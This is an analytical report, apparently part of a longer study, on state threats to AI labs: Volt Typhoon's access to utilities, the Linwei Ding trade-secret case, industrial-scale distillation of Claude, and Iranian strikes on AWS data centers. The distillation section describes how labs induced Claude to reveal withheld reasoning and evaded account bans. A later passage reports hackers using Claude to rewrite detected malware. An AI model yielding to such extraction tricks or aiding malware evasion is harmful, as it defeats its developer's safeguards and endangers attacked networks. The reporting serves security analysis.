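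Silent Train is a method in which the hackers link several hijacked devices into a new chain, use it to enter one target, then erase their traces and discard it. Michael Horka, the lead researcher, said in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) that the group could assemble a new chain in less than two minutes and that sessions averaged about four hours. Because the chains exist so briefly, the FBI has no standing network to take down.

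Lumen notified hundreds of victims, including telecommunications, energy and water companies, defense contractors and universities with military ties. The investigations that followed uncovered four confirmed zero-day campaigns and one likely campaign, mostly against software that companies use to manage many devices from one place. Horka cautioned that the findings did not cover all of the group's activity. Cisco's security researchers provided some outside support by linking key-stealing malware on Cisco's networking products to infrastructure that overlapped with Silent Train, according to *Cisco SD-WAN Zero-Day Exploitation Tied to Volt Typhoon's 'Silent Train' Network* (Kovacs, 2026).

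It is harder to establish whether the hackers are still inside particular utilities. The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities* reports that the industrial security company Dragos found them active through 2025. Dragos also saw them go beyond copying office data and interact directly with devices connected to operational networks. That puts them closer to the controls than in most of the cases in the 2024 advisory. A second group, which Dragos calls SYLVANITE, breaks into utilities and hands the access to Volt Typhoon.

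Rob Lee, the head of Dragos, said that several of the largest electricity companies could find and evict the group, but that many water utilities would never be able to. He said there were compromised sites that "we will never find". Dragos sells this kind of detection, so his claims call for some caution, but US officials also say that any count of victims is probably too low.

### What officials said and did in 2025 and 2026

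American officials kept warning about Volt Typhoon after the takedown. In December 2025 Zachary Tudor of Idaho National Laboratory, a government research center that studies grid security, told a House subcommittee that China-linked hackers were pre-positioned to attack the grid. He said Volt Typhoon's intrusions were meant as long-term positioning for disruption, The Washington Times (2025) reported. In April 2026 CISA and agencies from Britain, Germany, Japan and other countries warned about the hijacked devices that Volt Typhoon and other Chinese groups use to hide their activity, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026).

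On May 5, 2026, CISA launched CI Fortify, a program to help operators of critical infrastructure keep working during a conflict. Earlier advice had concentrated on finding and evicting intruders. CISA now told operators to assume, for planning purposes, that in a conflict attackers would already have some access to their operational networks, and that telecommunications, internet service and suppliers would be unreliable (Route Fifty, *CISA unveils CI Fortify to help secure critical infrastructure during conflicts*, 2026). It said operators should be able to isolate vital systems, keep them running in isolation, and rebuild whatever an attacker damages. The Washington Times (2026) reported that CISA's page on the program said Chinese hackers had already placed malware and access points that could "disrupt and destroy" operational technology. The planning assumption is deliberately pessimistic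 and does not prove that any given utility is compromised, but it shows that CISA would not rely on having removed the intruders.

Besides Volt Typhoon, a group called QTFY is also involved. It builds hacking platforms that conceal their users' location. In August 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the military's Cyber National Mission Force issued *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, 2026). QTFY has operated since 2018 and has traded malware within networks of freelance hackers, according to *China-Linked Hacking Group Targets Critical Infrastructure* (gHale, 2026). The same week, Jones (2026) reported in *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* on a federal operation against a years-long campaign that had used hijacked devices to reach key sectors and federal agencies.

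Exposure seems to have done the hackers little harm. The Washington Times wrote that Congress and successive administrations had made "little or no response" to Chinese intrusions. That overlooks the takedowns, but Volt Typhoon continued despite them and the publicity. When President Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, *Cyber Redlines and China* (Vish 2026) still argued that Trump should begin the effort to get the hackers out by raising the matter with Xi Jinping. E, the loss from exposure in the formula for a government's decision to attack, therefore looks small for gaining access in peacetime, but this is much weaker evidence about E for using that access.

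### The step from utilities to AI

The victims described in the 2024 advisory and the sectors listed by Lumen do not include AI labs or data centers. The advisory's closest example is that a hacker with access to building controls could interfere with the heating and cooling of server rooms. The agencies also investigated suspicious attempts to log in to one victim's cloud account but could not tie them to the group. Such attempts would matter to labs that keep their work in the cloud.

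The threat to AI data centers is an inference from the threat to power grids. An attacker able to black out a region could also stop its data centers once their backup power ran out. The investigations support the claim of access to grids, but they don't show that Volt Typhoon has access to a utility that supplies a major AI site, or that it would target such a utility.

Lumen found the group's activity concentrated in Hawaii, California and Texas. Its researchers attributed this to the military bases, satellite operators and supply networks in those states, which American forces would need in the Pacific. That explanation covers all three states, whereas an interest in AI would explain only California, home to most of the leading American labs, and Texas, which has some of the largest AI data centers. US officials likewise think the group's main aim is to slow a military response to an invasion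 of Taiwan. If they are right, a data center might lose power because it shares a grid with a naval base, but it would become a target in its own right only if Chinese planners thought the armed forces depended on it.

Other evidence is more relevant to the labs. Silent Train's victims included IT firms and companies that manage other businesses' computers, and such suppliers can have privileged access to their customers' networks. Energy Department facilities were also affected, according to sources cited in *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The department operates several of the government's largest supercomputers, though a breach at one of its facilities would not necessarily have reached them.

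The methods would work against a lab's network as well as a utility's, but they suit sabotage better than stealing weights, which are hard to copy unnoticed because the files are so large.

### China's account and American operations

China denies any involvement in Volt Typhoon. In reports published in 2024, its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center claimed that American intelligence agencies had fabricated the case to get bigger budgets, and linked the activity to a ransomware gang. The ransomware explanation fits the evidence poorly, because such gangs make money by announcing themselves and these intruders stayed silent for years. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that, at a private meeting in Geneva the previous December, Chinese officials had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The remarks were indirect, but the American delegation took them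 as an admission and a warning.

China has made almost the same accusation against the United States that American agencies make about Volt Typhoon. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, said that the NSA had broken into the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's standard time. Power grids, telephone networks and financial markets rely on accurate time. According to the ministry, the NSA began by stealing data from employees' phones in 2022, later entered the center's internal networks, and tried to reach a high-precision timing system to prepare the means to disable it.

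The American accusation has more independent support than the Chinese one. Microsoft, Lumen and Dragos have each tracked Volt Typhoon with their own data, and no comparable group of outside researchers has confirmed the Chinese account. But all three companies are American, and Western security firms seldom publish investigations of American operations, so the public record would look lopsided even if the two countries behaved alike.

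There is also evidence that the United States does this. In June 2019, *The New York Times* reported that US Cyber Command had placed potentially crippling malware inside Russia's power grid, partly as a warning and partly for use in a conflict. President Trump denied the story. If it was accurate, Chinese planners have good reason to assume that American hackers are in their grid too.

In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, added AI to the list of threats. Writing in the journal of China's internet regulator, he named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He wrote that some countries and organizations could now find flaws quickly and in bulk and carry out complex attacks, which put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat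 warning*, points out that Chen did not say anyone had used either model against China. Chen also said nothing about AI in China's own hacking. Earlier that year, leaked documents appeared to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on neighboring countries' infrastructure.

Chen's article bears on AI labs more directly than any of the American advisories. A government that regards particular American models as a danger to its power grid has a defensive reason to steal them, so that it can find the grid's flaws first, and a reason to disable them in a crisis. Chen proposed neither, and the article also criticized American export controls and promoted China's open models.

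### Why discovered access is ambiguous

Most of what investigators have seen Volt Typhoon do would be useful to a spy as well as a saboteur. A few actions point more clearly one way:

| What the intruders did | Use to a spy | Use to a saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| Copied the passwords of a whole network | Opens files and mail | Opens a path to the controls |
| Returned for years to refresh them | Keeps information coming | Keeps the option of an attack |
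| Took plans of relays and switchgear | Modest, for judging how strong the grid is | High, for deciding what to switch off |
| Tried default passwords on control equipment | Low | High, as a test of whether an attack would work |
| Took documents on military operations | High | Modest, for choosing targets |

Evidence for the last row became public only in October 2026. Horka says in *Silent Train* (Zetter 2026) that his team had seen the hackers remove documents about military operations, and that he thought they were combining espionage with pre-positioning. His account complicates the agencies' 2024 advisory, which contrasted the group's behavior with spying, but doesn't refute it, since the same team may do both and Lumen's researchers still agree that the group is preparing for a conflict.

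Official descriptions of the purpose of this access also vary. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) wrote that state hackers target Australian infrastructure "possibly" to spy or to pre-position. In August 2025, CISA and its partners said another Chinese campaign for long-term access to infrastructure networks was feeding a global espionage system. That activity overlaps with a group known as Salt Typhoon, but CISA's overview of Chinese threats lists both Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon as going beyond traditional espionage.

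The political scientist Ben Buchanan described the underlying problem in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2016). States break into one another's networks partly for defensive reasons, such as getting early warning of an attack. A state that discovers an intruder can't be sure of the motive, but it knows the same access would permit an attack, so it prudently prepares for one. Its preparations then alarm the intruding state.

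A crisis would make this worse, because defenders would search harder and find access that hackers had gained years earlier. If hackers gained footholds in American utilities at a steady rate and each lasted five years, only about 2% of the footholds existing six weeks into a crisis would date from the crisis itself. Even if the hackers had worked ten times as fast during those six weeks, the share would be about 19%. Most of what defenders found would therefore be old, but a government expecting war could mistake it for the start of an attack. Because the hackers routinely delete logs, investigators would have difficulty establishing when the access began.

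Conversely, a utility that mistakes a saboteur for a spy may decide that the breach can wait, or may leave the access partly open to watch the intruder. Under CISA's advisory, a victim who doesn't want to alert the hackers can reduce a stolen account's privileges instead of shutting it. The full remedy involves cutting the network off from the internet, resetting every password and checking each device at its edge, which a company might hesitate to do in the middle of a crisis.

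An AI lab that found an intruder in its systems would probably be too quick to assume theft, because its weights and methods are so obviously worth stealing. It would check what had left the network, but might take longer to check whether the intruder had altered a training run or prepared to stop one.

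## Known cases of spying on AI companies

The Volt Typhoon investigations mostly concerned utilities, but prosecutors, intelligence agencies and AI companies have described cases in which someone took an engineer's files, a model's answers or internal network data from an AI company. Nearly all of these cases occurred in peacetime, so they provide a baseline for judging what a crisis might add.

### Linwei Ding's two thousand pages

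Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019 to write software that helped its chips run AI work efficiently. His job gave him permission to read the documents he later took. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than two thousand confidential pages to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, but they did not include model weights.

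The U.S. Department of Justice indictment *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024) alleged that Ding pasted text from Google's files into the Apple Notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. This took no hacking skill and got past the system that Google used to flag suspicious transfers. About three weeks after the first upload, a Chinese startup offered him the job of chief technology officer. By May 2023 he was running his own startup, Zhisuan, while still employed by Google. One Zhisuan document mentioned Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

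Google took 19 months to find Ding's uploads. On December 2, 2023, he sent more files to a second account, and Google noticed and questioned him within a week. He told the investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google did not know about the roughly 500 files he had uploaded earlier. He then booked a one-way flight to Beijing and resigned. Google searched his network history and found the rest only after learning, around December 29, that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. Security footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office door while Ding was in China. The FBI carried out its first search on January 6, the day before his flight.

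In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. The Justice Department called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that prosecutors had not proved this and threw out those seven counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

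Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's application to a government talent program in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. They also argued that he meant to work with two state-controlled entities. Chhabria saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were part of the government or that he planned to give it any secrets. He wrote in his ruling that the evidence suggested only that Ding came to want "to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). Ding's lawyer had told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the files (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026).

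The theft counts stand, and each carried up to ten years in prison. Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). In October the US government sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities belonging to MiraclePlus, the Chinese startup investor that had backed it (China Money Network, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*, 2026). The sanctions law covers anyone who takes part in or benefits from a significant theft of trade secrets, so the government did not have to prove a link to the Chinese state. Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

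The 19 months matter more for lab security than the failed espionage charges. RAND puts an insider with legitimate access at OC3, two grades below the most capable state operations. Ding seems to have had no professional help, and Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Even so, Google found most of it only because Ding had pitched his company in public. An intelligence service would have told him not to do that, so his capture is weak evidence that a lab would catch a trained agent.

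Other accusations against insiders have mostly concerned business rivals. Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025, alleging that he copied confidential files about its Grok models after accepting a job at OpenAI. The same month, prosecutors in Taiwan charged three former employees of TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, with stealing manufacturing secrets for a Japanese equipment maker. Neither case involved an accusation of spying for a government, but both show that employees can carry secrets out of companies with strong reasons to guard them.

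### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation doesn't require an insider or a break-in. Developers often use it legitimately to turn a large "teacher" model into a small "student" that costs less to run, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies.

The student model's developer first sends the teacher model many questions and stores the answers. The student then goes through each answer one token at a time, assigning a probability, p, to the token the teacher wrote. Training adjusts the student's weights to minimize the sum of −log p. If training raises a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.5, for example, its −log p falls from about 2.3 to about 0.7. After enough examples, the student tends to write what the teacher would have written, even in answer to new questions.

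Someone who distills a rival's model without permission has the added problems of getting access to the model and seeing how it reasons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how Chinese labs dealt with both. Anthropic does not offer its Claude models in China, so the labs used proxy services that open thousands of accounts with false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen access keys.

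Claude's reasoning is harder to get because Anthropic withholds the raw text of what Claude works through before answering. Customers instead receive a coded reference that Claude can use to look up its earlier reasoning later in the conversation. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and induced Claude to turn them back into the full text. Alibaba attached the same instruction to every request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Another lab tested more than twelve thousand requests, each with a different trick. Most failed, and the lab built a larger campaign on those that worked.

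In February 2026, Anthropic first accused three labs of sending over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Fortune, 2026). By September it had named seven labs and given much larger numbers for five of them. These figures cover different periods, so the daily averages are a fairer comparison. The averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume that their campaigns ran for all three months.

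| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day | How it gathered or used them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | about 1.6 million | Collected written-out reasoning to train its Qwen models |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July | about 250,000 | Passed its own customers' requests to Claude and saved some of the results |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | about 860,000 | Did the same with selected customers who used outside coding tools |
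| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | about 200,000 | Had Claude clean up reasoning captured earlier |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | about 20,000 | Replayed its customers' sessions through Claude |

The other two labs relied on middlemen. SenseTime paid data vendors for transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller of American models. Anthropic thinks it did this to collect the exchanges of the reseller's users.

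These counts are Anthropic's own estimates of its competitors' behavior, and only Anthropic can see the logs. Its estimate for Alibaba also grew quickly. An earlier letter put the figure at 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. The later figure covers a longer period, in which traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. The number of exchanges may also overstate the number of training examples, since Moonshot and DeepSeek were using some of Claude's answers to serve customers and may have kept only some of them.

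In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA made a similar accusation in a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Anthropic's list includes all of these except StepFun, as well as Xiaomi and SenseTime. The firms had targeted OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok as well as Claude, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

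The agencies went further than Anthropic, writing that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' AI development strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop. The number of exchanges alone cannot establish that, because nobody outside the companies knows how good their models would have been without the harvested answers. An article in the law and policy journal Just Security also raises the question of how much ability the campaigns transferred. The effect was probably substantial, since Anthropic's own experiments found that distillation gives a large improvement with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

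### China's replies and what distillation misses

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusation "pure slander" when the White House made a version of it in an April memo, PC Gamer reported. An analysis published by Fudan University in Shanghai treats the dispute as preparation for American export controls on models and algorithms. A political motive is plausible, though it wouldn't make the logs false. The memo came a month before President Trump's trip to Beijing, where he was expected to seek economic concessions (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)).

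OpenAI had made an earlier accusation against DeepSeek in January 2025. DeepSeek's researchers responded that September in a *Nature* paper on R1, denying that they had trained the model on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the web pages used to train R1's underlying model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so it might have learned from them indirectly. Their response predates the 2026 campaigns, so it cannot settle what DeepSeek did in them.

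Even distillation from a very large number of outputs leaves out much of what a thief would want. The student model gets none of the teacher model's weights and little of the knowledge that went into making it, such as the training code, the data and the failed experiments. It can learn only from models that its developer can query. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public. Safeguards on a public model can also prevent a rival from copying the skills it most wants. Zhipu tried to distill the hacking skills of Claude Fable, gave up when the safeguards spoiled its results, and turned to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model, which it thought had weaker protection.

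Distillation also gives a rival no access to the lab's network, so it is useless for sabotage. The original model's safeguards don't carry over to the model trained on its outputs, so in that respect the new model is like a stolen one.

Moonshot and DeepSeek also unintentionally gave an American company their customers' data by passing the customers' requests to Claude. In those requests, Anthropic found working passwords to a Russian government database and surveillance footage submitted for analysis by a user it believes was affiliated with the Chinese military. Anthropic thinks the customers did not know their requests were going to Claude. An American intelligence agency would have had to work hard to get some of this material.

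### Break-ins and stolen weights

Few intrusions into the labs' own systems have been publicly confirmed, and the known ones did less damage than the file theft at Google. In July 2024 *The New York Times* reported that a hacker had entered an internal OpenAI discussion forum in early 2023 and taken details about the design of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, because its executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, later warned the board that the company was doing too little to keep its secrets from China.

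OpenAI has been more open about attempts that failed. In October 2024 it disclosed that SweetSpecter, a suspected China-based group, had posed as a ChatGPT user and emailed malicious attachments to its employees, which OpenAI's security systems blocked. In November 2025 OpenAI announced the next known loss. An attacker had broken into Mixpanel, a company that analyzed traffic on OpenAI's website for developers, and copied customers' names and email addresses. The attacker got no model or research data.

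Chinese labs have also reported attacks. In January 2025, as its R1 model was making it famous, DeepSeek restricted new registrations because of what it called large-scale malicious attacks. A Chinese security company told state television that the attacking IP addresses were in the United States. Attackers around the world rent American servers, so the addresses are weak evidence of who was responsible.

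Anthropic's September account includes a clearer case of a state-linked group stealing AI technology, though not from a frontier lab. The hackers, whom Anthropic links to the Russian group Midnight Blizzard, exported the mailboxes of at least two drone-component makers and stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system. They spent several days working out how the system was built. Anthropic found that they also used Claude throughout the operation, including to rebuild their malware whenever security products detected it. Russia was then at war in Ukraine, and the group targeted AI with an immediate military use.

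There appears to be no publicly known case of a state stealing the weights of a closed frontier model, but weights have leaked in other ways. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and within about a week someone had posted it online. In January 2024, an employee of a customer of the French company Mistral leaked a version of one of its older models. Both leaks came through people the developers had trusted with the weights, so neither required a government's involvement. Neither model was the best of its time.

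### How much the silence is worth

The absence of a known theft of frontier weights is weaker evidence that none has happened than it sounds. Suppose that states had stolen frontier weights five times, and that each theft had a 10% chance of becoming public. The chance that the public would have heard of none would be 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%. If each theft had a 50% chance of becoming public, that figure would fall to about 3%. The lack of public reports is therefore reassuring only if one thinks that thefts usually become public. Even a lab that noticed a theft would have to decide to disclose it.

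OpenAI kept its 2023 breach from the public for more than a year. Companies have more reason to publicize distillation, since it makes a rival's success look copied and supports the case for export controls. Anthropic describes the cases in its account as notable examples, not a typical sample. Criminal cases are also selective, because prosecutors can charge only people they can identify and reach. They could reach Ding because he was still in California when the FBI came. A foreign intelligence officer who copied the same files from Beijing would probably never be tried, and intelligence agencies that found the officer might prefer to keep watching.

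The public record is lopsided here too, because the NSA has no reason to disclose its operations against Chinese labs, and Chinese companies are no more likely to announce that an American agency has their research.

The connection between a company and its government is often the weakest part of the public evidence. In Ding's case, a court found it unproved. On distillation, the agencies claimed only that Beijing was probably aware, and Anthropic attributed the campaigns to labs rather than to the state. A government can still benefit from what a company takes for commercial reasons, and Chinese law requires organizations to support state intelligence work. The Jamestown Foundation found published research on how to hide distillation from the model's owner, much of it by people affiliated with the military, the defense industry or the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Such links could matter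 more in a crisis, when a government is more likely to ask companies for help.

### When access stops

In peacetime, distillation and open models probably lower the value of stealing weights. If a stolen model were worth 100 and a distilled one 80, theft would add only 20. A crisis that cut China off from American models could widen that gap. If the best remaining substitute were worth 50, the same theft would add 50. These numbers are invented to show the direction of the effect.

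A cutoff of Chinese access would have to work much better than today's bans. Anthropic already refuses service to China, but when it closed one pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. SenseTime did not need accounts because it could buy transcripts. Uren (2026) takes the pessimistic view in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. In a crisis, though, Washington could order measures that labs avoid now because they would also hurt honest users, such as checking every customer's identity or withdrawing the strongest models from public sale.

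Losing access to new answers from models like Claude would do little harm to a Chinese lab in the first weeks, because it could keep training on those it had already collected, and any new model would take time to build. State hackers and military users, who already reach Claude through intermediaries, would be affected immediately if they lost access. A group that relies on Claude to rewrite malware would need a replacement the same day. Chinese open models could do part of that work. A stolen copy of a model like Mythos could do more, and its developer could not shut it off.

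Stealing weights from a guarded network is work for an intelligence service, not for the companies that distill models. When one model was blocked, Zhipu looked for an easier one, as a business would. Stealing weights can take longer than a crisis lasts, so a government that expected to lose access would have reason to steal early, while relations were still fairly normal and its companies could still copy most of what they needed.

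## What states did to data centers, grids and networks in recent conflicts

States have more reason to delay sabotage than theft. Shutting down a rival's servers reveals the attacker and usually ends its access, so the attacker has reason to wait until the damage would matter most. States mostly waited in recent conflicts. The worst attacks on data centers, power grids and communications came in the first hours of open war or later in the fighting, and states did much less damage in crises that stopped short of war.

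### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, which responded by firing missiles and drones at Israel and the Gulf states that host American bases. The next afternoon, a fire broke out in a United Arab Emirates (UAE) data center owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. AWS at first reported only that "objects" had struck the building and that firefighters had shut off its power and generators, according to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. It later confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its UAE facilities and that another drone had landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. News reports differ on whether the Bahrain strike came on March 1 or March 2, and on whether Iran also used missiles. Amazon mentioned only drones in its statements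 about these first strikes.

Iranian drones hit three AWS data centers, damaging the buildings and their power supply. In some places, water from the fire suppression systems caused more damage. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, one of the few companies that rent out computing on a vast scale (Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*).

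AWS had designed its sites to survive the loss of a building by dividing each region into availability zones, which are physically separate data centers with their own power, cooling and network connections. The UAE region has three zones, and the strikes disabled two of them. The design works well against accidents, which seldom hit two zones at once. If each zone had an independent 1% chance of a long failure in a given year, the chance of losing at least two of the three in the same year would be about 0.03%. That calculation doesn't apply to a military attack, because an enemy can deliberately target several zones.

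The third zone kept running, but some of its services depended on the other two, according to AWS's statement, copied in Securiti's *Major Service Disruption*. Cloud storage typically spreads pieces of each file across zones so that the file can be rebuilt if one zone fails, but with two zones gone, too few pieces may remain. By March 3 customers could again save new files in the UAE and read them back, but AWS wrote that full access to older files depended on repairing the damaged infrastructure, according to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026).

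AWS told customers to restore their systems from backups in other regions, which customers have to arrange for themselves. Some had no such backups. Many banks, hospitals and government agencies had to wait for repairs because they must by law keep their data inside the country, according to *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026). Ukraine's parliament had relaxed a similar rule a week before Russia's 2022 invasion. When a Russian cruise missile hit a government data center early in the war, Ukraine was already moving much of the state's data to servers elsewhere in Europe, according to Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022).

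heise's *Two AWS data centers directly hit by drones* reports that the outage interrupted 25 AWS services and affected 34 more. The ride-hailing and delivery company Careem and several of the UAE's largest banks reported disruption. Iran then struck again, setting back the recovery.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| March 1–2 | Drones hit two UAE sites and land near one in Bahrain | Amazon |
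| Late March | Drone activity disrupts the Bahrain region again | Amazon |
| Early April | A second Bahrain zone fails, taking the whole region offline | Amazon, which did not describe the strike; Iran claimed one |
| April 30 | Restoring the UAE region will take several months | Amazon |
| July | Cruise missiles "destroy" the Bahrain site | Iran only |
| September 15 | Data held only in Bahrain, or only in one UAE zone, is beyond recovery | Amazon |

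Amazon told staff in April that the two worst-hit zones would be "unavailable for an extended period", in a memo seen by Kantrowitz (2026). The company stopped billing customers in the affected regions, which cost it $150 million in March alone, according to an Ars Technica article reposted on macaw.me (2026). In September, AWS wrote that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its backup design could withstand and promised its next update on the region for early 2027, as Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*. The damaged sites were therefore still out of service more than six months after a handful of drones hit them.

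*AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that most customers of the damaged data centers had restored their operations in other regions long before September. Little was still running in Bahrain by the time Iran claimed its July strike, so *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) found no effect on Amazon's services. Amazon's public status page did not confirm the strike.

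### Why Iran chose data centers

Iran's stated reasons changed during the war. In March, its Revolutionary Guards, the military force that answers directly to the supreme leader, said they had hit the Bahrain site because AWS supported the American military. The US military does run some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude for certain intelligence functions, according to Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). But a US Air Force contractor said the military keeps its sensitive cloud work in facilities in the United States, so the strikes may have done American forces very little harm.

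On March 31 the Guards named 18 American technology companies as targets, calling such firms "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets", according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026). Two days later they claimed another strike on Amazon in Bahrain as revenge for assassinations. By then a person familiar with the matter had told the Financial Times of damage there, and Bahrain's interior ministry had reported a fire at an unnamed company's site, according to Pattanaik's *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (2026). The Guards made their July claim after a ceasefire collapsed, and said the strike was retaliation for the American bombing of an unfinished nuclear plant.

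By autumn Iran had turned to economic threats. Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, told Press TV that Iran would target data centers and AI sites across the region if anyone attacked it again (*If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets*, 2026). In an interview CNN published on November 30, he predicted that such attacks would set off the "greatest economic crisis of the century". *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* (Stephen N R, 2026) points out that he gave no evidence for this and that American AI does not depend only on sites in the Middle East. Andreas Krieg, a security scholar at King's College London, thought the threat was also meant for Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and Doha, which could press Washington not to attack (cited in 文远, *伊朗警告：再开战将重击美国经济命脉*, China's *Global Times*, 2026).

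Iran first treated data centers as suppliers to an enemy army and later as valuable assets it could threaten. Both motives would apply to a war over Taiwan, and neither requires a view about the future of AI. Iran never said that it feared losing a race to superintelligence, the motive in the theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. In the spring the Guards also threatened Stargate UAE, a large AI campus planned for use by OpenAI, a frontier lab, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counted 29 technology facilities in four countries on Iran's list of targets, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

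The UAE had one of the densest air defenses in the world. By May 10 it had destroyed 551 ballistic missiles, 29 cruise missiles and 2,265 drones, but the few that got through disabled two zones. Six people told Reuters that the government has since begun to revise plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus, one of the largest outside the United States (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). It is considering smaller, scattered sites with air defenses and underground protection.

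### Attacks on grids and communications

Hackers began attacking power grids and communications networks before drones began attacking data centers, but with more modest results. Western governments blame most of the cases below on Russia, especially Sandworm, a hacking unit of its military intelligence service. American forces carried out the last one.

| Date | Target | Setting | Effect | How long it lasted |
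|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Three Ukrainian electricity distributors | Limited war in eastern Ukraine | About 225,000 customers lost power | Up to six hours |
| December 2016 | A substation near Kyiv | Limited war in eastern Ukraine | A loss of about 200 megawatts, a fifth of the city's use at that hour | Just over an hour |
| February 2022 | Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network | The hour before Russia's full invasion of Ukraine | Tens of thousands of modems failed across Europe | Days to weeks |
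| April 2022 | High-voltage substations in Ukraine | Open war | Ukraine said that it stopped an attack that could have left two million people without power | No confirmed blackout |
| October 2022 | A Ukrainian electricity company | Open war, during a missile barrage | A blackout of undisclosed size | Undisclosed |
| December 2023 | Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator | Open war | About 24 million customers lost service | About a week for most services |
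| December 2025 | More than 30 wind and solar farms and a heating plant in Poland | No war between Russia and Poland | Operators lost remote control of the farms, but nobody lost power or heat | Until engineers replaced damaged equipment |
| January 2026 | The power supply of Caracas, Venezuela | The American raid that captured President Nicolás Maduro | Much of the city went dark | Minutes for most people, up to 36 hours for some |

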